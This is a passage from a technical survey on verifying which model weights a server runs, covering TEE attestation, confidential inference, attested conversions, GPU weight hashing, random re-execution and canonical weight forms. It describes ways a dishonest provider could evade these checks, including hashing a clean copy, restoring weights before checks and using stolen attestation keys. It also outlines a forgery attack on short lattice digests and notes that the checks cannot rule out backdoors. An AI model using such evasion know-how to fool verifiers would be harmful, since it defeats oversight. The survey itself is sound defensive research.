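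This objection applies only if the server reads the disk twice. The loader in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* builds its tensors from the same bytes it has just hashed in memory, so it would be equally safe if it compared those hashes with a signed list. The practical advantage of dm-verity is that it works with an unmodified serving program. In both designs, the remote user needs an attestation to know that the check took place. Using both tools is sensible because a signature establishes that a release is genuine and an attested root ties the server to that release.

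*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that organisations make such checks a condition of deployment. An automated gate would examine a model's signatures, its records of origin and the safety of its file format, then admit the model, block it or hold it for a person to review. The paper assumes that many models will arrive without trustworthy records, so the gate needs the option of holding them. It gives a plan for testing the gate but no results yet.

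### Weights that must stay secret

Developers of closed models may want to run a model on someone else's machines without letting the machines' owner copy it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design for this in which the weights stay encrypted everywhere outside the TEE and a key server releases the decryption key only to approved software.

The program in the TEE, called the enclave, first creates a temporary pair of keys. It sends the key server an attestation that contains the public key. The key server checks that the attestation is genuine and describes the approved program, then encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key and sends back the encrypted key. Only the enclave has the private key, so the host can pass the message along but can't read it. The enclave then uses the model's key to decrypt the weights inside its protected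 memory.

The protection depends on who controls the key server. A cloud company's key service is the most convenient choice, but an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account could edit the access rules and decrypt the weights without touching the enclave. Running the key server on the developer's machine removes that risk, but the developer must then build a secure server and check attestations correctly. The key server can also run inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret the security levels proposed by the research organisation RAND as effectively requiring this for the models whose theft would be most dangerous.

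Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports on a developer preview of a similar scheme, the Weight Custody Manifest, from the company OPAQUE. A model's builder signs the conditions under which a machine may decrypt the weights, and can withdraw access later. OPAQUE says it ran the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence, because it uses made-up attestations in an ordinary Python program and the accompanying 91 tests don't cover the cryptographic verification of GPUs.

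These systems let the developer check where the weights are going, but they do not by themselves let the user check which weights arrived. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the enclave is a general-purpose loader, so its attestation looks the same for every model it runs. A developer could encrypt an unaudited model for the approved enclave, and the key exchange would succeed. To identify the model, the attestation also has to cover a hash of the weights. Modelwrap can do this for secret weights. It encrypts the disk, gives the key only to the attested enclave, and still includes the root hash in the measurement.

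### Attested conversions

All the checks so far compare files with a fixed hash, so they fail as soon as a provider quantises or fine-tunes the audited model. One remedy is to keep a trustworthy record of the conversion. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, built a system that runs operations on a model inside a TEE and attests to what went in and what came out. Their prototype uses Intel TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine, and an NVIDIA H100, a GPU with its own TEE. It works as follows:

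1. Someone who wants a record, called the initiator, sends the prover the name of an operation, the inputs or their location, and a challenge, a value that shows the record is fresh.
2. The prover saves the inputs to disk. The protected virtual machine reads them into its own memory and hashes what it has read.
3. The virtual machine carries out the operation, using the GPU where necessary, and hashes the outputs.
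4. It puts the operation's name, the challenge and all the hashes into the data field of a TDX report. The processor adds its measurement of the virtual machine's software and authenticates the whole report with a key that no software can read.
5. A separate Intel enclave checks the report and signs it.
6. The initiator passes the signed report to the verifier, who checks the signature, the challenge, and the measurements of the software and GPU. The verifier then compares the model hashes with reference values from an authority it trusts.

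For quantisation, fine-tuning or pruning, the system attests to the statement

M′ = F_k(M, tokenizer, settings, [adapter, data]),

where M is the original model, M′ is the converted one, F_k is operation number k from a fixed list, and the items in brackets are optional. The report contains a hash of each item, including k, and a signed token from the GPU.

Records form a chain when the output hash of each one equals the input hash of the next. Suppose an auditor has approved a model with hash A. One record shows that fine-tuning turned the model with hash A into one with hash B, and another shows that quantisation turned that model into one with hash C. A server that proves it loaded the model with hash C then also proves that its model descends from the audited one, without revealing the weights or training data to the verifier.

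The verifier doesn't have to repeat the conversion either. Liu and Tsai found that quantised files are hard to rebuild, but an attested conversion only has to run once. However, the verifier then has to trust a chip instead of its own computation.

Chantasantitam and colleagues hash the model, whereas Modelwrap hashes a disk image containing the model, so combining the two also requires proof that both hashes correspond to the same model. The system from Chantasantitam and colleagues already links hashes for datasets by computing two kinds of hash from the same data inside the TEE and attesting to the pair. The same approach should work for a model and its disk image.

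Datasets need two kinds of hash because they may be too large for the protected memory. In that case, the virtual machine must fetch records from an untrusted disk during fine-tuning, usually in random order, and an ordinary hash of that stream would depend on the order. Chantasantitam and colleagues convert each record to a large number and multiply the numbers together modulo a 2,048-bit prime, which gives the same product in any order. For example, if three records are converted to 3, 5 and 7 and the modulus is 11, the product is always 105 mod 11 = 6. If the disk supplies the second record twice and omits the third, the product is 75 mod 11 = 9, so the verifier can detect the change. Each number also depends on the record's position in the dataset, so the product also changes if the disk returns the wrong record for a requested position. The method requires the operation to read every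 record exactly once.

Chantasantitam and colleagues averaged five runs of each experiment. For Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters whose weights take up 15 gigabytes, they report these times:

| Operation | Without measurement | With measurement | Overhead as share of total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantising | 773.84 s | 812.92 s | 4.81% |
| Fine-tuning, data in memory | 268.30 min | 268.81 min | 0.19% |
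| Fine-tuning, data on disk | 258.07 min | 261.74 min | 1.40% |
| MMLU benchmark, data on disk | 7.80 min | 8.78 min | 11.24% |
| Answering one prompt | 14.54 s | 43.31 s | 66.43% |
| Answering a session of 50 prompts | 227.02 s | 256.19 s | 11.39% |

The paper's summary gives the overhead of common operations as below 11%, but two of these figures are slightly higher. The percentages divide the extra time by the total time with hashing, which makes them smaller than the more usual percentages, which divide by the time without hashing. By the usual measure, the session took 12.8% longer with hashing, and the single prompt took about three times as long. The runs with and without hashing were both inside TDX, so the comparison leaves out TDX's own overhead.

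Hashing the weights accounts for most of the extra time in the inference tests. It took 27 seconds for one prompt and 28 seconds for fifty, so the time hardly depends on the number of prompts. A server could hash its weights once and keep them in protected memory, so that later requests would not need another hash. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* similarly hashes its model only at startup. A conversion happens once and takes minutes or hours, so the overhead is already small enough to ignore.

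A bigger uncertainty is whether the method scales. The prototype has a single GPU with 94 gigabytes of memory, and its design assumes that the weights fit there. Chantasantitam and colleagues expect the method to extend to training across many machines, but leave open how to verify the combined records when some of the machines may be corrupt. They also checked their protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for ways an attacker could exploit a sequence of messages. It found none, but the check assumes that the chips and the protected virtual machine behave correctly.

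Signed statements are a lighter alternative. Maruseac says that version 2 of the model-signing format will collect several statements about a model in one file, such as the claim that model B is a quantised copy of model A. The first proposal put each statement on its own line, and he points out that someone could delete a line. Sharif's Internet-Draft, an individual proposal rather than an adopted standard, would have each stage of a model's life produce a signed record that refers to the previous one. A signature on such a record shows only who claims that the conversion took place, unless an attestation backs it. That may be enough for a customer if the publisher is honest, but it gives little protection against a dishonest prover, who can sign a false claim.

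### What a passing check leaves open

With Modelwrap, a valid attestation shows that every block the server read from its model disk belonged to the committed image, but not that the server computed its answers from those blocks. A program inside the TEE could load the approved files, discard them and fetch another model over the network. dm-verity would report no error because it checks only the model disk.

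Ruling out substitution therefore depends on the attested program, which someone has to inspect. The settings matter as much as the code, so the measured configuration would have to fix everything in the load manifest.

Inspecting source code helps only if the running program was built from that code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a fully reproducible build, in which each party compiles the program and confirms it gets the same file. Where that is impractical, experts can compare the compiled program with its source, or the parties can adopt a program that outsiders have already examined. Checking everything is a large job because an enclave also contains an operating system and software libraries, and a flaw in any of these could let an attacker take over. Cohere says its own code is open and builds reproducibly, and that it publishes the expected measurements in signed releases.

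The attested machine must also be the one that processes users' prompts. Otherwise a provider could obtain a genuine report from a server running the claimed model and send the prompts to a different server. Cohere prevents this by generating a key pair inside the TEE and including the public key in the attestation. The customer's software encrypts each request with that public key, so only an attested machine can decrypt it.

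Most of the computation happens on a GPU, a separate device with its own memory. If the GPU has no TEE, the weights leave the protected environment before the model runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe ways to attach an ordinary accelerator to the processor's TEE, but warn that this is not fully secure, partly because data travels to the accelerator unencrypted. On an H100 in confidential mode, the processor and GPU exchange keys and encrypt their traffic. Chantasantitam and colleagues use this mode and add the GPU's attestation to each record. Large models run on many GPUs at once, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the security of the links between GPUs as out of scope.

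None of this evidence concerns the model's behaviour. Tan and colleagues stress that integrity checks cannot rule out a backdoor, a hidden response that a rare input triggers. The signature, the root and every conversion record will still be valid if the backdoor was in the weights when the publisher signed them.

### Dependence on the chip makers

Each attestation ultimately depends on a key that a manufacturer built into a chip, so the verifier has to trust Intel, AMD or NVIDIA to have designed the chip correctly and kept its keys safe. The manufacturers often check the evidence as well. On Intel machines, Cohere's customers rely on an Intel service to check the attestation. On AMD machines, the customers' own software checks the processor's evidence but still uses an NVIDIA service to check the GPU. Intel offers proof that its service runs unmodified code, but that proof comes from Intel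 enclaves, so relying on it still requires trusting Intel.

Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in TEEs. Some attacks recover secrets from side channels, such as the time a computation takes, the power it uses or the traces it leaves in a processor's cache. Others need physical access, for example to place a device between the processor and its memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also list flaws in hypervisors, drivers and accelerators, and tampering with hardware before it reaches the data centre.

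Manufacturers can fix some of these flaws with updates, but an attacker may still start a retired version of an enclave that has a known flaw, and its attestation will be genuine. Verifiers therefore have to remove old versions from their approved lists and check the patch level in each attestation report.

Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude side channels and physical attacks from their security claims, and *Trusted Model Environment* excludes side channels. Excluding physical attacks is harder to justify here than when a TEE protects a customer's data from other cloud tenants or remote intruders, because the suspect is the provider, which may own the machines and be able to open them at any time.

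Stealing an attestation key would defeat all the methods in this section that rely on attestation. As Help Net Security notes, a verifier cannot tell from a valid signature whether an attacker has extracted the key from the hardware. With such a key, a provider could sign a report containing the approved root and run any model it wanted on an unprotected machine. The Merkle tree would still be sound, but no kernel would be enforcing it. The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key, but only after someone discovers the theft.

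The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, aims only to make attacks on TEEs uneconomic or otherwise not worth attempting. That may be enough to deter a company that wants to save money by secretly serving a smaller model. A state hiding a banned model from inspectors would have far more to gain and could spend far more on breaking its own chips.

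## Hashing weights once they are in GPU memory

dm-verity checks weights as the server reads them from disk, so it cannot detect a change that happens later. The loader may cast or quantise the weights on their way to the GPU, and an attacker with access to the machine may alter them after they arrive. Some transfers also bypass the CPU. NVIDIA's GPUDirect can copy data from storage or from another machine straight into GPU memory, so a program that hashes data in CPU memory never sees it.

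One remedy is to have the GPU hash the weights in its own memory. This digest is computed from the loaded arrays, so a verifier should compare it with the digest of L(checkpoint, manifest), the bytes that an honest load would produce.

### Hashing with thousands of threads

*Sentry*, a Python library from two researchers at Purdue University, hashes models on NVIDIA GPUs and checks the result against the publisher's signature. An ordinary hash is a poor fit for a GPU because each step depends on the result of the previous one, while a GPU gets its speed from running thousands of threads at once. Sentry uses a Merkle tree, which removes most of this dependence. It splits the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and has a separate thread hash each one. A second program then builds the upper levels of the tree. Its threads work in groups of up to 512, and a full group reduces 1,024 digests to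 one.

The largest model in the tests, GPT2-XL, has 1.6 billion parameters. At four bytes each, they fill about 786,000 blocks. One round of hashing in full groups reduces these to 768 digests, and a second round produces the root.

Because the tensors lie scattered across GPU memory, the program also needs a way to find them all. Sentry offers three:

- The coalesced variant copies all the tensors into one new buffer and hashes that.
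- The per-layer variant builds a separate tree for each tensor and then combines the roots. An auditor can use the separate digests to confirm that fine-tuning changed only certain layers.
- The in-place variant leaves the tensors where they are. A lookup table gives each thread the address and length of its block, and the last block of a tensor may be shorter than the rest.

For GPT2-XL, the coalesced variant needs 8,623 MB of extra memory, which is more than the roughly 6,440 MB the model's weights take up at four bytes each. This is consistent with a buffer rounded up to the next power of two, 8,590 MB, plus 34 MB of digests. A server that has filled its GPUs with a large model is unlikely to have room for a second copy of the weights. The in-place and per-layer variants each need only 54 MB, but the per-layer variant is usually the slowest of the three, especially for models with many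 small tensors. It took longer on an image model with 60 million weights in 932 layers than on one with 143 million weights in 38 layers.

The variants generally give different digests for the same model, so the publisher and the verifier have to use the same one. The digests differ because a coalesced block can contain the end of one tensor and the start of the next, while an in-place block ends with its tensor. Sentry's published algorithms for the Merkle digest hash only the tensors' contents, in order, so a signature would have to cover the tensors' labels separately.

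Sentry compares its in-place Merkle hashing with ordinary Sigstore signing, which hashes the model sequentially on the CPU using hashlib, Python's standard hashing library. On an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, the in-place method was between 11 times as fast (the small GPT-2 with SHA-256) and 269 times as fast (GPT2-XL with SHA-3). The speedup is smaller with SHA-256 because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. With that hash, no variant on this GPU was more than 30 times as fast as the CPU. The baseline also ran sequentially on a 64-core processor, so a CPU program that built the same tree using all the cores would probably narrow the gap.

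The SHA-256 trees gave identical digests on NVIDIA RTX A6000, V100, A30 and A100 GPUs. Hashing uses integer operations, which don't round, so it avoids the small differences between chips that affect a model's calculations.

These tests did not cover the direct transfers that motivated the design, because the developers ran GPUDirect in a compatibility mode that still sends data through CPU memory. The tested models were also small. Kimi K2's disk image holds more than 80 times as much data as GPT2-XL's weights, and the model needs many GPUs.

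*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) proposes a similar system from Intel Labs that does address models spread over several GPUs. It uses SYCL, a programming standard for chips from different makers, to compute SHA-256 or SHA-384 hashes. Each GPU hashes its own part of the model, and the system combines the results in a Merkle tree. If the model is too large for the available memory, the system loads, hashes and discards one chunk at a time. This streaming method checks a file as it passes through the GPU, but it cannot check the copy that will answer users, because none of the chunks stay in memory.

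Spoczynski and Melara claim that it cuts the time to check a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds and adds less than a millisecond of delay per gigabyte, but they don't name the hardware behind either figure. The second figure is close to the physical limit. By their estimate, a high-end GPU can read about 3 terabytes a second from its memory, so just reading a gigabyte takes a third of a millisecond. Moving that gigabyte to the GPU over a PCIe 5.0 connection takes about 31 milliseconds at the 32 gigabytes a second they quote. If hashing approaches the claimed speed, it would add little to the time a server already spends loading a model.

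### Digests that add up

A Merkle root depends on how the program arranges the tree. If each GPU builds a tree for its own part, a server with two GPUs and a server with four will generally end up with different roots for the same model. Sentry also implements a lattice hash, which avoids this problem by adding the digests of the blocks:

LtHash(M_1, …, M_k) = h(M_1) + h(M_2) + … + h(M_k) mod q.

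Here M_i is a block of data and h turns it into a list of n numbers of d bits each. The program adds the lists position by position. With q = 2^d, it drops any carry beyond d bits.

Facebook used the method to keep copies of a database consistent (*Open-sourcing homomorphic hashing to secure update propagation*, 2019). When a row changes, a server subtracts the hash of the old row from the digest and adds the hash of the new one, without reading the rest of the database. The same approach would work for a fine-tuned model in which only a few tensors have changed.

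A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so an attacker could swap two blocks of weights without changing the digest, even though the network would compute something else. When q is 2^16, adding 65,536 copies of the same block also leaves the digest unchanged, because each number in it changes by a multiple of q. Putting each block's index in front of its contents before hashing prevents both problems. Facebook does this with row numbers. The text of *Sentry* also specifies a block index, but the pseudocode for its per-layer variant adds only the layer's index. A program that followed the pseudocode exactly would not detect a swap of two blocks within one layer.

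The following example uses invented numbers. A model has four blocks. GPU A holds blocks 1 and 2, and GPU B holds blocks 3 and 4. The toy hash produces two numbers, and q is 16.

| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of block 1 with its index | 3 | 14 |
| Hash of block 2 with its index | 9 | 5 |
| Sum on GPU A | 12 | 19 mod 16 = 3 |
| Hash of block 3 with its index | 12 | 7 |
| Hash of block 4 with its index | 6 | 11 |
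| Sum on GPU B | 18 mod 16 = 2 | 18 mod 16 = 2 |
| Sum of the two GPUs' results | 14 | 5 |
| All four blocks on one GPU | 30 mod 16 = 14 | 37 mod 16 = 5 |

Each GPU sends only one short digest, and the sum of these digests equals the digest of the unsharded model. This works if every block lies wholly on one GPU, keeps the index it had in the unsharded model, and enters the sum exactly once.

Ordinary sharding can violate the first condition. Suppose a matrix in bfloat16 has 4,096 columns, so each row fills one 8,192-byte block. Splitting the matrix by rows keeps every block whole. If the engine splits it by columns between two GPUs, each GPU gets half of every row and no complete block, and the sums no longer match. The verifier could instead define blocks as half-rows of 4,096 bytes, labelled with the tensor's name and position, which would stay whole under either split. Splitting the columns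 among more GPUs would require smaller blocks.

If every GPU holds a copy of the same small tensor, adding every copy's hash to the total changes the digest, but hashing only one copy leaves the others unchecked. A sensible procedure would hash all the copies, confirm that the hashes match, and add only one of them to the total. The program would also have to leave out padding and undo any fusing or repacking.

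### A lattice digest can be too short

Sentry follows Facebook's open-source implementation but shortens the digest from 2 kilobytes to 64 bytes. Each number still has 16 bits, so the digest holds 32 numbers instead of 1,024. A 64-byte digest is ample for an ordinary hash (SHA-256 uses 32 bytes), but a lattice hash needs a longer one because an attacker can exploit the addition.

Wagner, in *A Generalized Birthday Problem*, studied the task of choosing one value from each of k lists so that the chosen values cancel out. With two lists of n-bit values, this is the ordinary search for a collision, which takes about 2^(n/2) steps. With four lists, Wagner's method takes about the cube root of 2^n, and more lists make it faster still. The usual estimate, when k is a power of two, is

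k × 2^(n / (1 + log2 k)) steps.

The method also works for nonzero targets, so it can search for a sum that equals a given digest. *Wagner's k-Tree Revisited* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists LtHash among the hashes vulnerable to preimage attacks that use this method.

An attacker could use it to disguise a harmful model. He starts with the weights he wants users to run and makes a list of many slightly different versions of each block. In a block of 2,048 four-byte weights, flipping or keeping the last bit of 26 of them gives 67 million versions and hardly affects the network. The attacker then looks for one version from each list such that the hashes add up to the digest of the approved model. The index doesn't prevent this, because every version of a block has the same index.

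| Blocks the attacker varies | Steps for 64 bytes (n = 512) | Steps for 2 kilobytes (n = 16,384) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 2^173 | about 2^5463 |
| 1,024 | about 2^57 | about 2^1499 |
| 524,288 | about 2^45 | about 2^838 |

GPT2-XL has enough blocks for the last row. At a billion steps a second, 2^45 steps take about ten hours. A real attack would be slower because the lists take up a lot of memory, a problem that Ding and colleagues examine. Even so, 64 bytes is far too short for this hash to withstand deliberate forgery. Sentry is meant to catch people who tamper with a stored model, and they could mount this attack.

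The 2-kilobyte digest makes this attack infeasible, although the figures in the last column are not its security level, because other attacks on lattices may take less computation. Using the longer digest for the whole model would add almost no overhead, since each GPU sends only one. Temporary storage is a bigger problem, because GPT2-XL has about 786,000 blocks, and keeping a 2-kilobyte digest for each would take 1.6 gigabytes. A program could avoid this by adding each digest to a running total, or it could use larger blocks. Sentry's Merkle variants don't add digests, so the attack doesn't affect them.

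### Who runs the hash

A correct digest is useful only if it is computed from the weights in memory that are used to answer users. Sentry assumes an honest operator who wants to know whether someone tampered with a download. A dishonest provider can skip the hash and send the digest the verifier expects. It can also hash a clean copy of the weights while using a different copy to answer users, or load the approved model, pass the check and then change the weights.

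The last of these is a time-of-check to time-of-use attack, in which the attacker changes data after a program checks them and before it uses them. Spoczynski and Melara argue that hashing on the CPU allows such an attack, because the weights still have to travel to the GPU and anyone who controls the connection could alter them on the way. Hashing on the GPU avoids this risk, but a malicious device that can write to GPU memory, or a bug that lets one program overwrite another's data, could still change the weights after they are hashed.

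The sample PyTorch loader from Spoczynski and Melara reads a file, has the GPU hash the contents, and then opens the file again to load the model, so Tinfoil's objection to signature checks applies here too. Hashing the tensors after loading would avoid this problem.

Hashing inside a TEE is the most direct way to deal with a dishonest owner. The attested program would hash the tensors in protected GPU memory, use those same tensors to answer users, and block any later change to them. Sentry suggests GPU enclaves as a way to relax its assumption that the user is honest. Spoczynski and Melara plan to use Intel's TDX Connect, which extends a protected virtual machine to devices such as GPUs, but they list hardware attestation as a future capability. The verifier would have to trust the chip maker, as with the H100's confidential mode.

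Repeating the hash while the server runs would shorten the gap. One of Spoczynski and Melara's examples repeats the check every 30 seconds. At 3 terabytes a second, reading 80 gigabytes of weights takes at least 27 milliseconds, so frequent checks look practical if the hashing can keep up with that read speed. But a provider that controls the schedule can restore the approved weights just before each check.

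A verifier can send a random challenge at an unpredictable time and require the server to include it in the hash, so the provider cannot prepare the answer in advance. To check the answer, the verifier needs either the weights or a list of single-use challenges and answers that a trusted auditor computed beforehand. A correct answer still doesn't show which copy of the weights is serving users, because a provider can keep a clean copy in spare memory, on disk or on another machine and hash that copy when the challenge arrives.

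### Memory checks and random re-execution

MIRI has drafted a system for rival states that does not rely on TEEs, because it expects that such states would not trust commercial vendors to withstand foreign governments, or even their own. Its optional memory checks use response times to limit where a clean copy could be stored. The verifier requests randomly chosen parts of the data that should be in a server's memory, and a device under the verifier's control times the replies. Local memory responds in roughly 0.1 to 0.2 microseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes 1 to 2 microseconds and reading it from a very fast solid-state drive takes about 3. The verifier outside the facility would receive only hashes of the replies, so the weights stay secret.

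Timing alone cannot rule out two models in the same memory, so MIRI describes a second check, in which the server fills all its free memory with random data that it cannot compress. If the server can then quickly return any part the verifier asks for, it has no room left for a hidden model. Filling the memory of a whole group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their drives would take hours. A server also needs that free memory for its normal work, so it has to delete the random data before serving users, and the provider could then load another model.

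The main part of the design avoids this problem by checking the computation itself. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Simple devices called network taps hash all the traffic that enters or leaves a group of servers. The verifier receives the hashes, while the provider keeps the traffic and records which model and settings produced each answer.
2. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The provider has to supply the matching traffic and the details needed to repeat the computation.
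3. These go to an isolated set of computers inside the provider's own facility. It includes at least three systems, one trusted by the provider, one by the verifier and one by a third party.
4. Each system confirms that the traffic matches the hashes, runs the stated model again and compares the result with the recorded answer. It can also check whether the model is on an agreed list. The three compare their verdicts before anything leaves the facility.

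The provider commits to its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check, so it cannot use the approved model for only those answers. If another model produced an answer, rerunning the request on the approved model should give a different result. The rerun must reproduce the original arithmetic closely enough to distinguish this difference from rounding error.

Random sampling keeps the cost down. If a fraction p of the answers came from the wrong model and every check on such an answer succeeds, n checks find at least one with probability

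1 − (1 − p)^n.

With 300 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching a provider that cheats on 1% of answers. For a provider that cheats on 0.1%, the same chance takes 3,000 checks. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the data centre. A provider that substitutes a cheaper model to save money has to do it often, so sampling would catch it easily. Sampling is much weaker against rare misuse. If one answer in a million comes from a forbidden model, 3,000 checks have only a 0.3% chance of finding one. MIRI accepts that cheating too small to matter may escape detection, and relies on the fear of discovery to deter the rest.

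The design also needs physical security, because a hidden cable or radio link would let the servers send out answers that no tap records. Inspectors would have to guard the wiring and monitor the building for stray signals. MIRI calls the document a working draft and invites experts to point out its mistakes. As far as its author knows, nobody has shown that timing measured over a network can distinguish one server's memory from another's. The arrangement of mutually distrusting processors inside the taps also still needs engineering tests and trial attacks.

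## Networks with different weights and the same function

Every digest described so far changes when the weights change, even if the network still computes the same function. The strictest kind of semantic hash avoids this in two steps. A program rewrites the network N in a canonical form C(N), one agreed representative of all the equivalent ways of writing it, and then applies an ordinary cryptographic hash:

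digest(N) = SHA-256(C(N)).

Tools that sort tensors by name before hashing already put the tensors in a standard order. Here the canonicalization C has to put the weights themselves in a standard form, and it should give two networks the same bytes exactly when they compute the same function. A substitute can pass the check if C gives two different functions the same form, and an honest server can fail it if C gives one function two forms.

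### Symmetries of the weights

A symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the output the same for every input, at least in exact arithmetic. Take a layer of hidden units that use the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z):

y = V ReLU(Wx + b) = Σ v_i ReLU(w_i · x + b_i).

Unit i has incoming weights w_i (a row of W), a bias b_i and outgoing weights v_i (a column of V). Reordering the units does not change the output y as long as each unit keeps its own row, bias and column. A layer of 4,096 units has 4,096! possible orders, a number with more than 13,000 digits.

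Rescaling preserves the network's function because ReLU(az) = a ReLU(z) for any positive a. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a and dividing its outgoing weights by a therefore leaves the output unchanged, and each unit can have its own a. Smooth activation functions such as GELU lack this property. Many current language models use gated units, which compute SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU is another smooth function. In these units, multiplying u by any nonzero factor, even a negative one, and dividing the outgoing weights by the same factor preserves the output, but doing the same with g does not.

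Attention layers allow more than reordering and rescaling. In each attention head, the matrices W_Q and W_K produce a query q and a key k, and the head uses only their dot product. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W_Q with M W_Q and W_K with M^(−T) W_K (M^(−T) is the inverse of M's transpose) leaves that product alone:

(Mq) · (M^(−T) k) = qᵀ Mᵀ M^(−T) k = q · k.

The head's values pass to the output matrix W_O through a weighted sum, so replacing W_V with N W_V and W_O with W_O N^(−1) leaves the head's output unchanged for any invertible N. In a head with 128 dimensions, N has 16,384 free numbers. M has far fewer in models with rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the word's position. Applying M before or after any of these rotations must give the same result, so M can only rotate and scale each pair, which leaves 128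 free numbers.

Another symmetry changes weights throughout the model. Each layer of a transformer reads from a shared vector h, called the residual stream, and adds its result to it. Let Q be a rotation (any matrix with QᵀQ = I, which includes reflections). If we multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by Q on the left, and every matrix W that reads from it by Qᵀ on the right, the stream becomes Qh and each reading matrix still produces the same output, WQᵀQh = Wh.

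Whether the stream can be rotated without changing the function depends on the normalisation between the stream and the matrix that reads it. RMSNorm divides h by the root mean square of its coordinates, which no rotation changes. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Unequal gains would interfere with the rotation, but one can merge them into the next matrix first. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which a rotation can change. For example, a quarter turn takes (3, 4) to (−4, 3) and changes the mean from 3.5 to −0.5. The symmetry would require LayerNorm's output to turn as well, from (−1, 1) to (−1, −1), but LayerNorm gives (−1, 1) for both vectors. With LayerNorm, the symmetry holds only for rotations that keep the direction (1, 1, …, 1) fixed or reverse it.

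If the matrices that write to the stream subtract the mean in advance, RMSNorm can replace LayerNorm, and the stream can then be rotated in any way, with matching changes to the weights, without changing the network's function. Some models also normalise each layer's result, with unequal gains, just before adding it to the stream. These models don't allow general rotations, because there is no matrix between the gains and the stream to absorb them.

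QuaRot and SpinQuant, two quantisation methods from 2024, use these rotations. A few coordinates of the stream are often much larger than the rest, which forces a coarse rounding step on all of them. A suitable rotation spreads the large values out, for instance by turning (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). QuaRot uses randomised rotations, and SpinQuant learns them. Both merge rotations into the weights, which changes nearly every weight before any rounding to 4 bits. A verifier comparing the original tensors with the rotated, unrounded ones would find little resemblance, although the two models agree up to floating-point error.

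### A network with two hidden units

A small network shows what a canonical form can do:

f(x) = 2 ReLU(3x + 1) − ReLU(x − 2).

We can write each unit as (incoming weight, bias, outgoing weight), so that the network is the list (3, 1, 2), (1, −2, −1). If we double the first unit's incoming weight and bias, halve its outgoing weight, and then swap the two units, the list becomes (1, −2, −1), (6, 2, 1), but the function stays the same. At x = 1, for example, both versions give 8.

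Computing a simple canonical form takes two steps. The first scales each unit by a power of two so that the absolute value of its incoming weight is at least 1 and less than 2, and adjusts the outgoing weight to compensate. The second sorts the units by incoming weight, then bias, then outgoing weight. The last row of the table uses a factor of 3 instead of 2.

| Version | Stored units | Canonical form |
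|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 1, 2), (1, −2, −1) | (1, −2, −1), (1.5, 0.5, 4) |
| Swapped and doubled | (1, −2, −1), (6, 2, 1) | (1, −2, −1), (1.5, 0.5, 4) |
| Swapped and tripled | (1, −2, −1), (9, 3, 2/3) | (1, −2, −1), (1.125, 0.375, 16/3) |

The first two forms are identical, so their SHA-256 digests match. Scaling by a power of two changes only the exponent of a binary floating-point number, so it involves no rounding unless the result leaves the format's range. The third form is different because no power of two can undo a factor of 3.

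Dividing each unit by its own incoming weight seems to be a better rule because, in exact arithmetic, it turns both (3, 1, 2) and (9, 3, 2/3) into (1, 1/3, 6). However, 2/3 has no finite binary expansion, so no binary floating-point format can store it exactly. Bfloat16 stores it as 171/256, or 0.66796875, so the tripled network computes 2.00390625 ReLU(3x + 1) instead of 2 ReLU(3x + 1). This is a slightly different function, so an exact canonical form should give it a different digest.

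Rounding the canonical form to bfloat16 removes the difference in some cases but not all. Here the outgoing weight becomes 9 × 171/256 ≈ 6.012, which rounds to 6. Rounding fails for a unit with incoming weight 5 and outgoing weight 193. Its canonical outgoing weight is 5 × 193 = 965, which rounds to 964. If the incoming weight is tripled and the outgoing weight divided by three, the file stores 15 and 64.5 (the nearest bfloat16 value to 64.33). The canonical outgoing weight is then 15 × 64.5 = 967.5, which rounds to 968.

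### What scaling and sorting miss

In a deep network, two units tie in the sort if they have the same incoming weights and bias. Only their outgoing weights can then decide their order, but the order of those weights depends on how the program sorts the next layer. Merging the two units avoids this circularity. They always produce the same value, so the merged unit can use the sum of their outgoing weights, though that sum may need rounding.

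Some units never affect the network's output. If every input to the example network lies between 0 and 1, ReLU(x − 2) is always zero, so changing its outgoing weight from −1 to 1,000 has no effect. A canonical form should delete the unit, but deleting it is correct only for that range of inputs. In a deep network, finding out whether any allowed input can activate a unit may be hard.

Other equivalences don't come from any of the symmetries above. For every x,

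ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) − 1.

Both sides are networks with two hidden units, and the right-hand one has an output bias of −1. Reordering and rescaling cannot turn one network into the other, because scaling a bias of 0 cannot give 1.

In principle, networks that differ only by a rotation of the residual stream can be put into a canonical form. A program could find the directions in which the token vectors vary most and use them as the new axes. A rotated copy would give the same axes except for their signs, which need a separate rule. If the vectors vary equally along two of these directions, the method would not determine those axes uniquely. Computing the axes also takes long floating-point calculations, and the last digits of the results will generally differ between the original and the rotated copy.

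Coarser rounding doesn't solve this. If the calculation shifts each of 8 billion weights by a millionth of the rounding step, each weight has about a one-in-a-million chance of crossing a rounding boundary. About 8,000 of them will then round differently, and one is enough to change the digest.

### How hard equivalence is to decide

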